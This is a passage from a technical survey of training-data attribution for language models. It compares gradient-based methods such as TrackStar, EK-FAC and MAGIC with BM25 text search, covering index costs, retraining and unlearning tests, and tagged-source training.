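$$G(z) = R^{-1/2} P\, \frac{\nabla \text{Loss}(z)}{\sqrt{V}}, \qquad \text{score}(z, q) = \frac{G(z)}{\lVert G(z) \rVert} \cdot \frac{G(q)}{\lVert G(q) \rVert}$$

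The matrix *R* in the fourth step is a weighted average of one matrix from the training passages and another from the queries. For C4, the query matrix has a weight of 0.99. The queries all use similar sentence templates, so when *R* came from the training passages alone, passages that merely resembled a template came up for many queries. Adding the query matrix reduces the weight of roughly 1,000 directions that the queries share, so what distinguishes one fact from another counts for more.

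The fifth step may look like tidying up, but the method works badly without it. A passage's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so a long or repetitive passage can have a very large one. Suppose that the two-parameter example also includes a long document, C, with the gradient (60, 0). The scores are then:

| Document | Gradient | Plain dot product | With inverse Hessian | Also scaled to length 1 |
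|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | 5 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| B | (1, 3) | 4 | 3.1 | 0.98 |
| C | (60, 0) | 60 | 6 | 0.30 |

C wins by size alone until the last column, even though it does nothing to the second parameter.

Chang and colleagues saw the same problem on C4, where leaving out this step often retrieved long, irrelevant passages. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a proponent and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Without either the fourth or the fifth step, the average rise for the top ten proponents was 0.04%. Scaling to length 1 raised this to 1.95%, and adding the fourth step raised it to 2.11%. Scaling also increased the share of queries with a passage stating the fact in the top ten from 1.5% to 39.3%, though BM25 is better at finding such passages.

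This result is a little surprising, because a passage with a larger gradient should move the model further. Chang and colleagues conclude that the scaling removes noise. But it also removes the units, so a TrackStar score, which lies between −1 and 1, is useful for ranking passages but no longer estimates how much a passage changed the probability of the answer.

Because TrackStar uses only the final model, it may also give a low score to a passage that the model learned from early in training. Once a model has learned a common fact, the gradients of passages that state it shrink, because the model has little left to learn from them. Chang and colleagues suggest this as one reason why, for the most frequent facts, fewer of the proponents stated the fact.

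### The cost of a gradient index

TrackStar's index of C4 takes up 87 terabytes. At 7 bytes per token, infini-gram's index of the same text would take about 1.1 terabytes, so TrackStar's is nearly 80 times as large. The size of TrackStar's index depends on the number of passages, not their length. At the same size per passage, an index of the 3.16 billion documents used to train OLMo 2 32B Instruct would need at least 750 terabytes.

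Computing a gradient means running the model forwards and then backwards over the text, which is also most of the computation in training on it. Building the index should therefore take about as much computation as one pass of training over the corpus. TrackStar's model was trained for two passes over C4, so indexing probably took around half as much computation as pretraining.

| | Text index (infini-gram) | Gradient index (TrackStar) |
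|---|---|---|
| Size for C4 | About 1.1 TB | 87 TB |
| Main work in building it | Sorting the text | Running the model over every passage |
| What it depends on | The corpus and the choice of tokens | The corpus and one version of one model |
| Work for each query | A few dozen steps per lookup in each shard | Comparison with all 365 million passages |

A gradient index is specific to one model, which matters most for a project that keeps releasing new ones. The three models that OLMoTrace first covered share a single text index of their pretraining data, but each would need its own gradient index because the same document has a different gradient in each model. Further training also changes the gradients, so an index built for a base model only approximates one for the chat model trained from it.

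### Capability Provenance in Olmo 3 7B

In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used TrackStar to study which kinds of training text support different abilities in Olmo 3 7B. This is the Capability Provenance study, and Riedl presents its finding about literature and social reasoning. The researchers scored 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion unique documents in the model's pretraining data, less than half a percent.

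They found the scores of individual documents too noisy to show which parts of the corpus support an ability, so they averaged them over groups. A classifier had assigned each web page and PDF one of 24 topics, such as Literature, and one of 24 formats, such as Q&A Forum, which gives 576 groups. The researchers took 10,000 documents from each group, or all of them if there were fewer. For a test with questions *Q* and a group of documents *D*, the group's score is

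$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{|D|\,|Q|} \sum_{d \in D} \sum_{q \in Q} \text{score}(d, q)$$

Averaging thousands of scores largely cancels their random errors, but it doesn't remove an error that affects a whole group, such as one caused by the layout of the group's pages.

The queries were from four multiple-choice tests, which were SocialIQA for social reasoning, ARC-Challenge for scientific reasoning, and the social science and STEM parts of MMLU for knowledge of those subjects. The researchers computed the documents' gradients with the base model, but used the post-trained Instruct model for the queries because it follows test prompts more reliably. The dot products therefore compare gradients from two different models, which adds another approximation.

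SocialIQA's scores across the 576 groups had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.22 with those of the other three tests, which had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. Its highest-scoring group was Literature in the Customer Support format, 16 standard deviations above the average group. For the other three tests, the same group was 1.9 to 7.3 standard deviations below average.

That group contains only about 34,000 of more than a billion documents. Its score is an average per document, so it suggests that individual documents in the group tend to have an unusually strong effect, not that the group as a whole contributed much to the model's social reasoning. A group of ten million documents with a modest average could easily have contributed more.

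To test the scores, the researchers made the base model unlearn selected documents, which means training it further so that it loses what they taught. For each topic, they compared the 200 highest-scoring documents with 1,000 random ones, according to HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the study's data page. With 24 topics and three runs of each, this gave 72 comparisons per test. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost after unlearning the high-scoring documents:

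| Test | Median extra loss, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The scores clearly passed one of four tests. For SocialIQA, unlearning 200 chosen documents did more damage than unlearning 1,000 random ones. For ARC-Challenge, it did slightly less damage, though the larger random sets made this a demanding comparison. The experiment compares documents within a topic, so it only indirectly supports the study's main finding, which concerns differences between groups.

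Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes the test as a way to find out what would happen if the researchers deleted the data. But in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) themselves call unlearning an imperfect proxy for retraining. Lost knowledge can return when the model trains on other, independent facts, and unlearning can unintentionally damage related knowledge.

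The project took about 37,000 H200 GPU hours, including the sorting and the unlearning. That comes to about $74,000 at $2 an hour, the rate Ai2 used in its estimate for training Olmo 3. HCAI-Lab has published the gradient index and the scores of individual documents, so other researchers can reuse them for this model and this sample.

### Shrinking the index

LoRIF, the method of Li and colleagues, uses the fairly simple structure of a single document's gradient to save storage. It can often approximate a 64 × 64 table of gradient values by multiplying a column of 64 numbers by a row of 64, so it stores 128 numbers instead of 4,096. Li and colleagues use part of the saving to keep larger projections, which improve accuracy more than storing each table more exactly.

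In one test, LoRIF compared 1,000 queries with 233,000 training examples in 7 seconds. LoGRA, an earlier method that stores the full tables, took 211 seconds and spent 96% of that time loading gradients. LoRIF also worked on the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus, but with only 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, while C4 has almost 100 times as many passages.

*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) also compresses stored gradients. On fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, its method reproduced reference rankings more accurately than other methods using the same storage. Those rankings were themselves influence estimates, so the result shows that compression loses little information, but not how well the rankings predict the effects of retraining.

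Software has also improved. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that ran several attribution methods on a 110-billion-parameter model with four H200 processors. It was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library. Each speed test covered only 512 passages of 512 tokens, about a quarter of a million tokens, so the tests are better evidence of the model size the library can handle than of how well it would search a full corpus.

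Another approach avoids storing gradients. The dot product of two gradients is the same in either order, so one can train the model briefly on the answer and measure how the probability of each training text changes. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, do this in both directions, making the answer first more likely and then less. But each new answer requires running the changed model over all the candidate texts.

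### Predicting the results of retraining

A direct way to test an attribution method is to remove random sets of training examples, retrain the model each time, and check whether the method predicted which removals would change an answer most. Researchers report the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes, where 1 is perfect. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) ran this test on a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2B, removing 1% of the fine-tuning examples at a time. Two leading methods did no better than guessing, while their own method, MAGIC, scored 0.97.

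MAGIC gives every training example a weight and treats the entire training run as one calculation that turns those weights into a model. It works backwards through every step of training to find how a small change in each weight would affect the model's answer. This gives the exact derivative without approximating the Hessian or assuming that training has converged. MAGIC still predicts the effect of removing data by extrapolating linearly from small weight changes, and its predictions are less accurate when researchers remove a larger share of the data, such as 20%.

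MAGIC also fixes the order of the examples and every other source of randomness, so it predicts how this particular model would have turned out, without noise from random differences between training runs. The training must be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights has a predictable effect, and ordinary training sometimes needs adjustments to meet this requirement.

The main obstacle is cost, since each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. That is affordable for a small fine-tuning run, but Olmo 3 Think 32B cost about $2.75 million to train and evaluate, so tracing one of its answers would cost between $8 million and $14 million.

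*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed for large batches of queries. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so one backward pass can measure a weighted combination of many answers with the same computation as a single answer. The method estimates the scores for every answer in the batch from a few well-chosen combinations. With equal computation, it beat the alternatives on an image classifier and on a language model with 92 million parameters, which is much smaller than the models people trace.

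A method that predicts the effect of random removals may also fail to find the documents whose removal would change a habit. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports an attempt to stop OLMo models from telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the fine-tuning documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", but the habit remained after the researchers removed the 10% of documents that various attribution methods ranked highest. For most of the habits they tested, none of the methods, including the well-known influence-function method EK-FAC, did better than removing documents at random.

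A whole document may be too large a unit for this purpose. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Coalson and colleagues tried to make a small model less toxic. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic output reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores reflected toxic passages, but they also reflected common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. Penalizing about 2% of the tokens during pretraining instead reduced toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level, with little loss of fluency, in models of up to a billion parameters.

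## Text search and gradient-based attribution compared on the same facts

BM25 and TrackStar both return a ranked list of texts, so Chang and colleagues could compare their results on the same 5,415 facts. BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, while TrackStar was much better at finding passages that make the model more likely to state it.

The facts came from T-REx, a dataset that links simple facts to the Wikipedia sentences that state them. Each fact became a prompt, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", and an answer, "USA". The researchers balanced the sample to include facts whose two names appear together in only a few C4 passages and facts whose names appear together in hundreds of thousands. They always searched for the correct answer, even for the roughly 29% of these facts that the 8-billion-parameter model got wrong.

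They used three measures:

- Mean reciprocal rank (MRR), also used in the code-snippet test, is the average over all facts of 1/*r*, where *r* is the rank of the first text that states the fact.

- Recall at 10 is the share of facts for which at least one of the first ten texts states the fact.
- The tail-patch score measures influence by the change in the answer's probability after one more training step on a single retrieved text.

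Chang and colleagues restarted from the finished model for each text and averaged the change in the answer's probability over the top ten texts. A score of +2% means that one step raises this probability by two percentage points on average, for example from 30% to 32%.

The researchers searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences first, then all of C4. They also tested Gecko, a Google embedding model that compares texts by meaning.

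| Texts searched | Method | MRR | Recall at 10 | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Sentences labelled as stating the fact | – | – | +0.52% |
| Wikipedia | BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | +0.41% |
| Wikipedia | Gecko | 0.620 | 0.794 | +0.31% |
| Wikipedia | TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.496 | +0.90% |
| C4 | BM25 | 0.687 | 0.845 | +0.83% |
| C4 | Gecko | 0.636 | 0.826 | +0.54% |
| C4 | TrackStar | 0.338 | 0.515 | +2.11% |

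In 84.5% of cases on C4, at least one of BM25's first ten passages stated the fact, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. But a training step on one of TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer (the tail-patch score) about 2.5 times as much as a step on one of BM25's. The difference is not simply between matching words and matching meaning, because Gecko, which matches meaning, found facts about as well as BM25 and had a lower tail-patch score. BM25 and Gecko compare texts without using the model that gave the answer, while TrackStar uses that model's gradients.

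On Wikipedia, even the sentences labelled as stating the fact raised the probability less than TrackStar's choices did. The model trained on C4 and not on these sentences, so the Wikipedia test shows how a sentence can affect the model but not what the model learned from it. The C4 test covers the model's training text.

The result held for two other prompt wordings, with TrackStar's tail-patch score at least twice BM25's each time. A language model judged which C4 passages stated the fact, and a manual check found errors in 13% of the passages it accepted and 11% of those it rejected. Errors of that size are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

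### Influential passages that don't state the fact

Chang and colleagues looked at what TrackStar had found instead. These passages all ranked first for their fact:

| Prompt and answer | Passage | Possible connection |
|---|---|---|
| Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema's native language: Dutch | A record of his birth in Amsterdam | People born in Amsterdam usually speak Dutch |
| Alemayehu Shumye's place of death: Addis Ababa | A biography of a professor called Alemayehu Mariam, who writes about Ethiopia | The first name suggests Ethiopia |
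| Lars Johansson's language: Swedish | A family record of a Lars Johan Larsson | The names are Swedish |
| Disneyland is named after: Walt Disney | "Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw" | Places often share a name with their founder |
| Cadillac's city of origin: Detroit | An announcement for a comics podcast | None apparent |

The birth record doesn't state the answer but is reasonable evidence for it. The passages about other people called Alemayehu and Lars may have trained the model to associate names with countries, which is enough for a good guess about someone from their name alone. The podcast is probably an error by TrackStar.

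For facts whose two names occur together in 100 to 1,000 C4 passages, nearly 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact. Another 40% contained at least part of one of the names. Across all the facts, 62% of the retrieved passages contained at least part of the answer, so many of them may just have made that answer more likely in general.

The researchers also traced the model's own answers to 1,592 prompts where its answer was marked wrong. For 28.5% of them, TrackStar found a passage that stated the model's answer, often because that answer was also correct. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the dataset expected "comedian", and he is both. Most of the other passages matched only part of the prompt or answer. Someone looking for the source of a false claim may find no document that makes it, because the model guessed from true but incomplete information.

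TrackStar ranked fact-stating sentences higher as models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters and as each model trained for longer. Chang and colleagues take this to mean that better models rely more on texts that state the facts. It might also mean that TrackStar's estimates are more accurate for better models, which MRR alone can't rule out. Even for the largest model, the texts that stated a fact still differed greatly from those TrackStar ranked as most influential. The difference may be smaller for Olmo 3 32B, which has four times as many parameters and trained on far more text, but nobody seems to have measured it.

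### How far to trust the tail-patch score

The tail-patch score favours gradient methods. In their simplest form, these methods use the product of two gradients to predict the effect of one small training step, and a tail-patch carries out that step. BM25 uses no information about the model, so it would be surprising if it scored higher.

TrackStar's advantage was not guaranteed, though, because the version closest to that simple prediction, without the Hessian correction or scaling, scored far below BM25 on C4. Berdoz and colleagues' method trains on the answer instead of the documents, which is close to running the tail-patch test in reverse. They report that it consistently beat TrackStar, BM25 and Gecko on a version of the tail-patch score that counts falls in probability as well as rises.

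TrackStar also has an advantage because it could choose any ten of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, while an average fact had only 2.5 sentences labelled as stating it. The comparison shows that some sentences affect the model more than the ones stating the fact, but not that the ones stating the fact have little effect.

A more serious problem is that one more training step on a text doesn't show how the model would have turned out without it. Suppose a model learned where Carleton College is from 20 pages, halfway through training. Without those pages it might never have answered correctly, but another step on any of them would change almost nothing, because the model already gives the right answer. The results are consistent with this explanation. Wikipedia sentences stating a fact raised the answer's probability by 0.32% when the model already answered correctly and by 1.10% when it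 didn't. A tail-patch measures how much a text can still change the model, which may be little even if the text changed it a lot earlier in training.

### Removing the texts and retraining

The data for a better test comes from an earlier benchmark by Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They fine-tuned Google's mT5 model on Wikipedia sentences with a name missing from each, picked facts the model had learned during this training, and tested how well each method found the sentences that stated them. BM25 had an MRR of 0.776, compared with 0.677 for the best alternative, which combined gradients with the model's internal representations.

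That comparison favored the gradient method, because it had to rank only a few hundred candidates per fact, including every correct one. When Chang and colleagues tested TRAK, another gradient method, its MRR was 0.401 with 300 wrong candidates per fact but 0.001 on all 19.6 million sentences.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, used the 2022 data to test the effect of removing training examples. They fine-tuned a small version of mT5, with 300 million parameters, on about 1.56 million examples and chose 50 facts that it had learned. They used each method to select 11,522 examples, which is the number labeled in the data as stating one of the 50 facts, and repeated the fine-tuning without them. Models retrained with nothing deleted got 86% of the facts right on average.

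The researchers also tried a change to the gradient methods. The ordinary gradient for a token with probability *p* includes a factor of 1 − *p*:

$$\nabla \log p = (1-p)\; \nabla \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

When the model gives a token a probability of 99%, this factor shrinks the token's gradient a hundredfold, so the tokens that state a well-learned fact hardly affect the document's score. Yu and colleagues removed the factor by using the gradient of the log-odds (on the right) for the training examples.

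| Examples deleted | Share of the fact-stating examples deleted | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All those labelled as stating a fact | 100% | 9 |
| BM25's choices | 76% | 15 |
| TRAK's choices | 13% | 8 |
| TRAK's choices, with log-odds | 24% | 40 |
| EK-FAC's choices | 17% | 30 |
| EK-FAC's choices, with log-odds | 27% | 44 |

Deleting every example labelled as stating the facts did far less damage than deleting the examples EK-FAC selected, most of which didn't state them. This result supports Chang and colleagues' conclusion using a test that removes data instead of adding it, although the model is much smaller and the test covers only fine-tuning.

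Deleting the labelled examples caused only a small fall, possibly because the labels miss some sentences that state a fact. A model can also infer facts from related ones. Akyürek and colleagues note that it could learn Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence saying he was born in Honolulu. Their version of mT5 had also been pretrained on all of Wikipedia, and the small version probably had been too, so it may already have been close to the right answers.

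The examples EK-FAC chose were not specific to the 50 facts. Deleting those chosen with log-odds also lowered scores on other facts of the same kinds by 15 points, while scores on facts of different kinds barely changed. Some of the deleted examples must have taught the model how to answer a type of question, much as the sentence about Gerlaw City might help it answer a question about Disneyland.

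*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split in larger models. On the 2022 data with Llama 3.1 8B, BM25's top 50 results included 86.6% of the supporting examples, while the top 50 from LESS, a gradient method, included 3.6%. The model still gave 39.3% of the facts correctly when retrained without BM25's top ten results, and 29.3% when retrained without LESS's.

### How shared wording affects the comparison

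BM25's lead at finding facts depends on the training text and the query sharing words, including names. Akyürek and colleagues also built a dataset of invented facts, in which the same entity could appear as "entity-4" or "IV-entity". On this dataset, the gradient method had a perfect MRR and BM25 scored 0.877.

Jiao and colleagues reduced the overlap in another way. For each of 20 common answers, they replaced the answer in half of the training examples with a wrong one, such as Canada instead of Italy. After training on examples like "Caciocavallo was created in the country of Canada", a model might say that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada. The task was to find the altered examples behind such errors.

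For Llama 3.1 8B, ranking training examples by the cosine between gradients put 62.6% of the examples that caused errors in the first 50 results, compared with 31.3% for BM25. Removing the gradient method's top ten examples for each answer and retraining cut the wrong answers to 1.0%, compared with 27.3% for BM25. However, an example can cause an error without supporting the answer, as when a sentence about cheese leads to a wrong claim about where Ferrero died. This benchmark measures how well a method finds the cause of an error, so it doesn't change BM25's better record at finding support.

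Yu and colleagues built a test in which the documents that taught the model a fact are also the ones that state it. They taught Qwen3.5-4B invented functions that each always return the same value, so the model could have learned each value only from the documents that state it. Text search with BM25 found nearly all of these documents because each function has a unique name. Of the gradient-based methods, TrackStar found 14% on average and EK-FAC 59%.

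A perfect measure of influence should have found them all, so some of the difference between influence and support in Chang and colleagues' experiment may come from errors in TrackStar's results rather than from how the model learned.

Yu and colleagues fixed much of this by using log-odds and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised TrackStar to 96% and EK-FAC to 100%. When they added irrelevant documents worded like the queries, the modified EK-FAC stayed at 100%, but the modified TrackStar reached only 13%. BM25 still found nearly everything, using a tiny fraction of the compute.

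Gradient-based attribution sometimes beats BM25 on facts. *Under the Influence* (2026), which studied influence functions on both grammar and facts, found that at most 35% of the functions' top ten results for a fact were relevant, but BM25 did worse.

BM25 also doesn't reliably distinguish documents that support a claim from those that only resemble it. In *FASTTRACK*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024) searched for the claim that Alloy Digital's network reaches more than 100 million visitors a month. BM25's second result contradicted the claim in almost the same words, giving the figure as 95 million. When the researchers paraphrased their queries to the 2022 dataset, the share of correct first results fell from 83% to 62%.

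FASTTRACK sorts the corpus into small groups by topic, then has a language model read the promising groups and decide which texts support a claim. On VitaminC, a dataset that pairs evidence for a claim with similar-looking evidence against it, FASTTRACK had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.91, compared with 0.55 for BM25. It still makes mistakes, such as when GPT-4 rejected a text about the premier of Taiwan because it failed to match "premier" with "president of the Executive Yuan", the title used in the claim.

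FASTTRACK's second step could also check the documents in OLMoTrace's panel, which number at most a few hundred. It would reject documents that merely share a phrase with the answer, but it couldn't find supporting documents that the exact-span search had missed.

### Exact spans and influence

These results don't measure how well OLMoTrace would perform. In these experiments, BM25 searches all the candidate texts for shared words, in any order and at any distance. OLMoTrace, as Liu and colleagues designed it, first fetches documents that share an exact span with the response, then uses BM25 only to rank them. A page that calls Carleton "a liberal arts college in the USA" could rank well in a BM25 search for the college's country, but OLMoTrace might never fetch it. OLMoTrace also traces a whole response, while each query here concerns one short answer.

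Exact matching would therefore probably find fewer supporting documents than BM25. Its tail-patch score is harder to predict. Training on a long, distinctive phrase should make that phrase more likely, unless the model has already learned it well. For a short stock phrase, a training step on one more copy would probably raise its probability very little.

Nobody seems to have tested exact spans directly against influence. The deletion experiment by Ken Liu and colleagues showed that exact copies matter as a group for long passages, but it didn't compare them with documents chosen by a gradient method. *DataDignity* (2026) includes a baseline that compares the short runs of tokens in an answer with those in each document, but the paper's task is to find the source document, not to measure its effect on the model.

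A suitable method exists for small models. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) uses 1,000 trained versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to estimate how each of 1,500 training records affects the model's prediction for every other record, including records with near-duplicates. The same approach could show whether records that share an exact span with an output influence it more than records on the same subject.

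A tail-patch comparison would take less compute. For a set of answers from a small OLMo model, one could select documents with OLMoTrace, BM25 over the whole corpus, TrackStar and random sampling, then train the model for one step on each. This test would have the weaknesses of any tail-patch test, but it would at least show whether documents with an exact match raise the probability of the answer more than random ones do.

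### Models trained to name their sources

A third approach is to build the tracing into the training. *DebugLM*, from March 2026, gives each training dataset a tag and trains the model on two versions of every example. One is the ordinary question and answer. In the other, a special marker comes before the question and the dataset's tag comes after the answer. The training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{standard}} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{debug}}$$

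where the two terms are the prediction losses on the two versions and *β* sets the weight of the second. Users get normal answers, and a developer who adds the marker to a prompt gets an answer followed by a tag.

The researchers used five datasets, covering fictional authors, medical advice, common misconceptions, safety and hazardous knowledge. They asked the model new questions of each kind and checked whether it gave the right tag. For comparison, they tried to identify the dataset from the answers of a model trained without tags. With Llama 3 8B as the base model, the results were:

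| Method | Correct dataset |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 58.0% |
| Embedding search | 90.9% |
| Longest sequence of shared words (ROUGE-L) | 94.4% |
| DebugLM | 95.9% |
| A separate classifier with 1 billion parameters | 98.0% |

BM25 is a weak baseline here. It was right at least 82% of the time on three of the datasets, but only 15% of the time on the questions about misconceptions and never on hazardous knowledge. ROUGE-L, which matches words that appear in the same order in both texts, even if they aren't adjacent, needed no special training and came close to DebugLM.

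DebugLM did better than the alternatives when there was less text to work from. When answers had to be a single letter, text-matching methods mostly failed, while DebugLM still gave the right tags. It also handled much finer tags, such as one for each of 199 fictional authors.

These tests don't show that the tagged dataset influenced the answer. They count a tag as correct if it names the dataset that the question belongs to, and a model could learn to recognise medical questions without tracing where its answers came from. The small classifier works this way, and it scored higher. Testing influence would require retraining the model without one dataset and checking whether answers tagged with that dataset changed more than the others.

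The method also doesn't work on models already trained without tags, such as the current OLMo models. Its tags identify a dataset or part of one, so a developer could learn which collection to inspect but not which document to read. The researchers leave open whether the approach would work with millions of overlapping sources, and OLMo 2's training data contains more than 3 billion documents.
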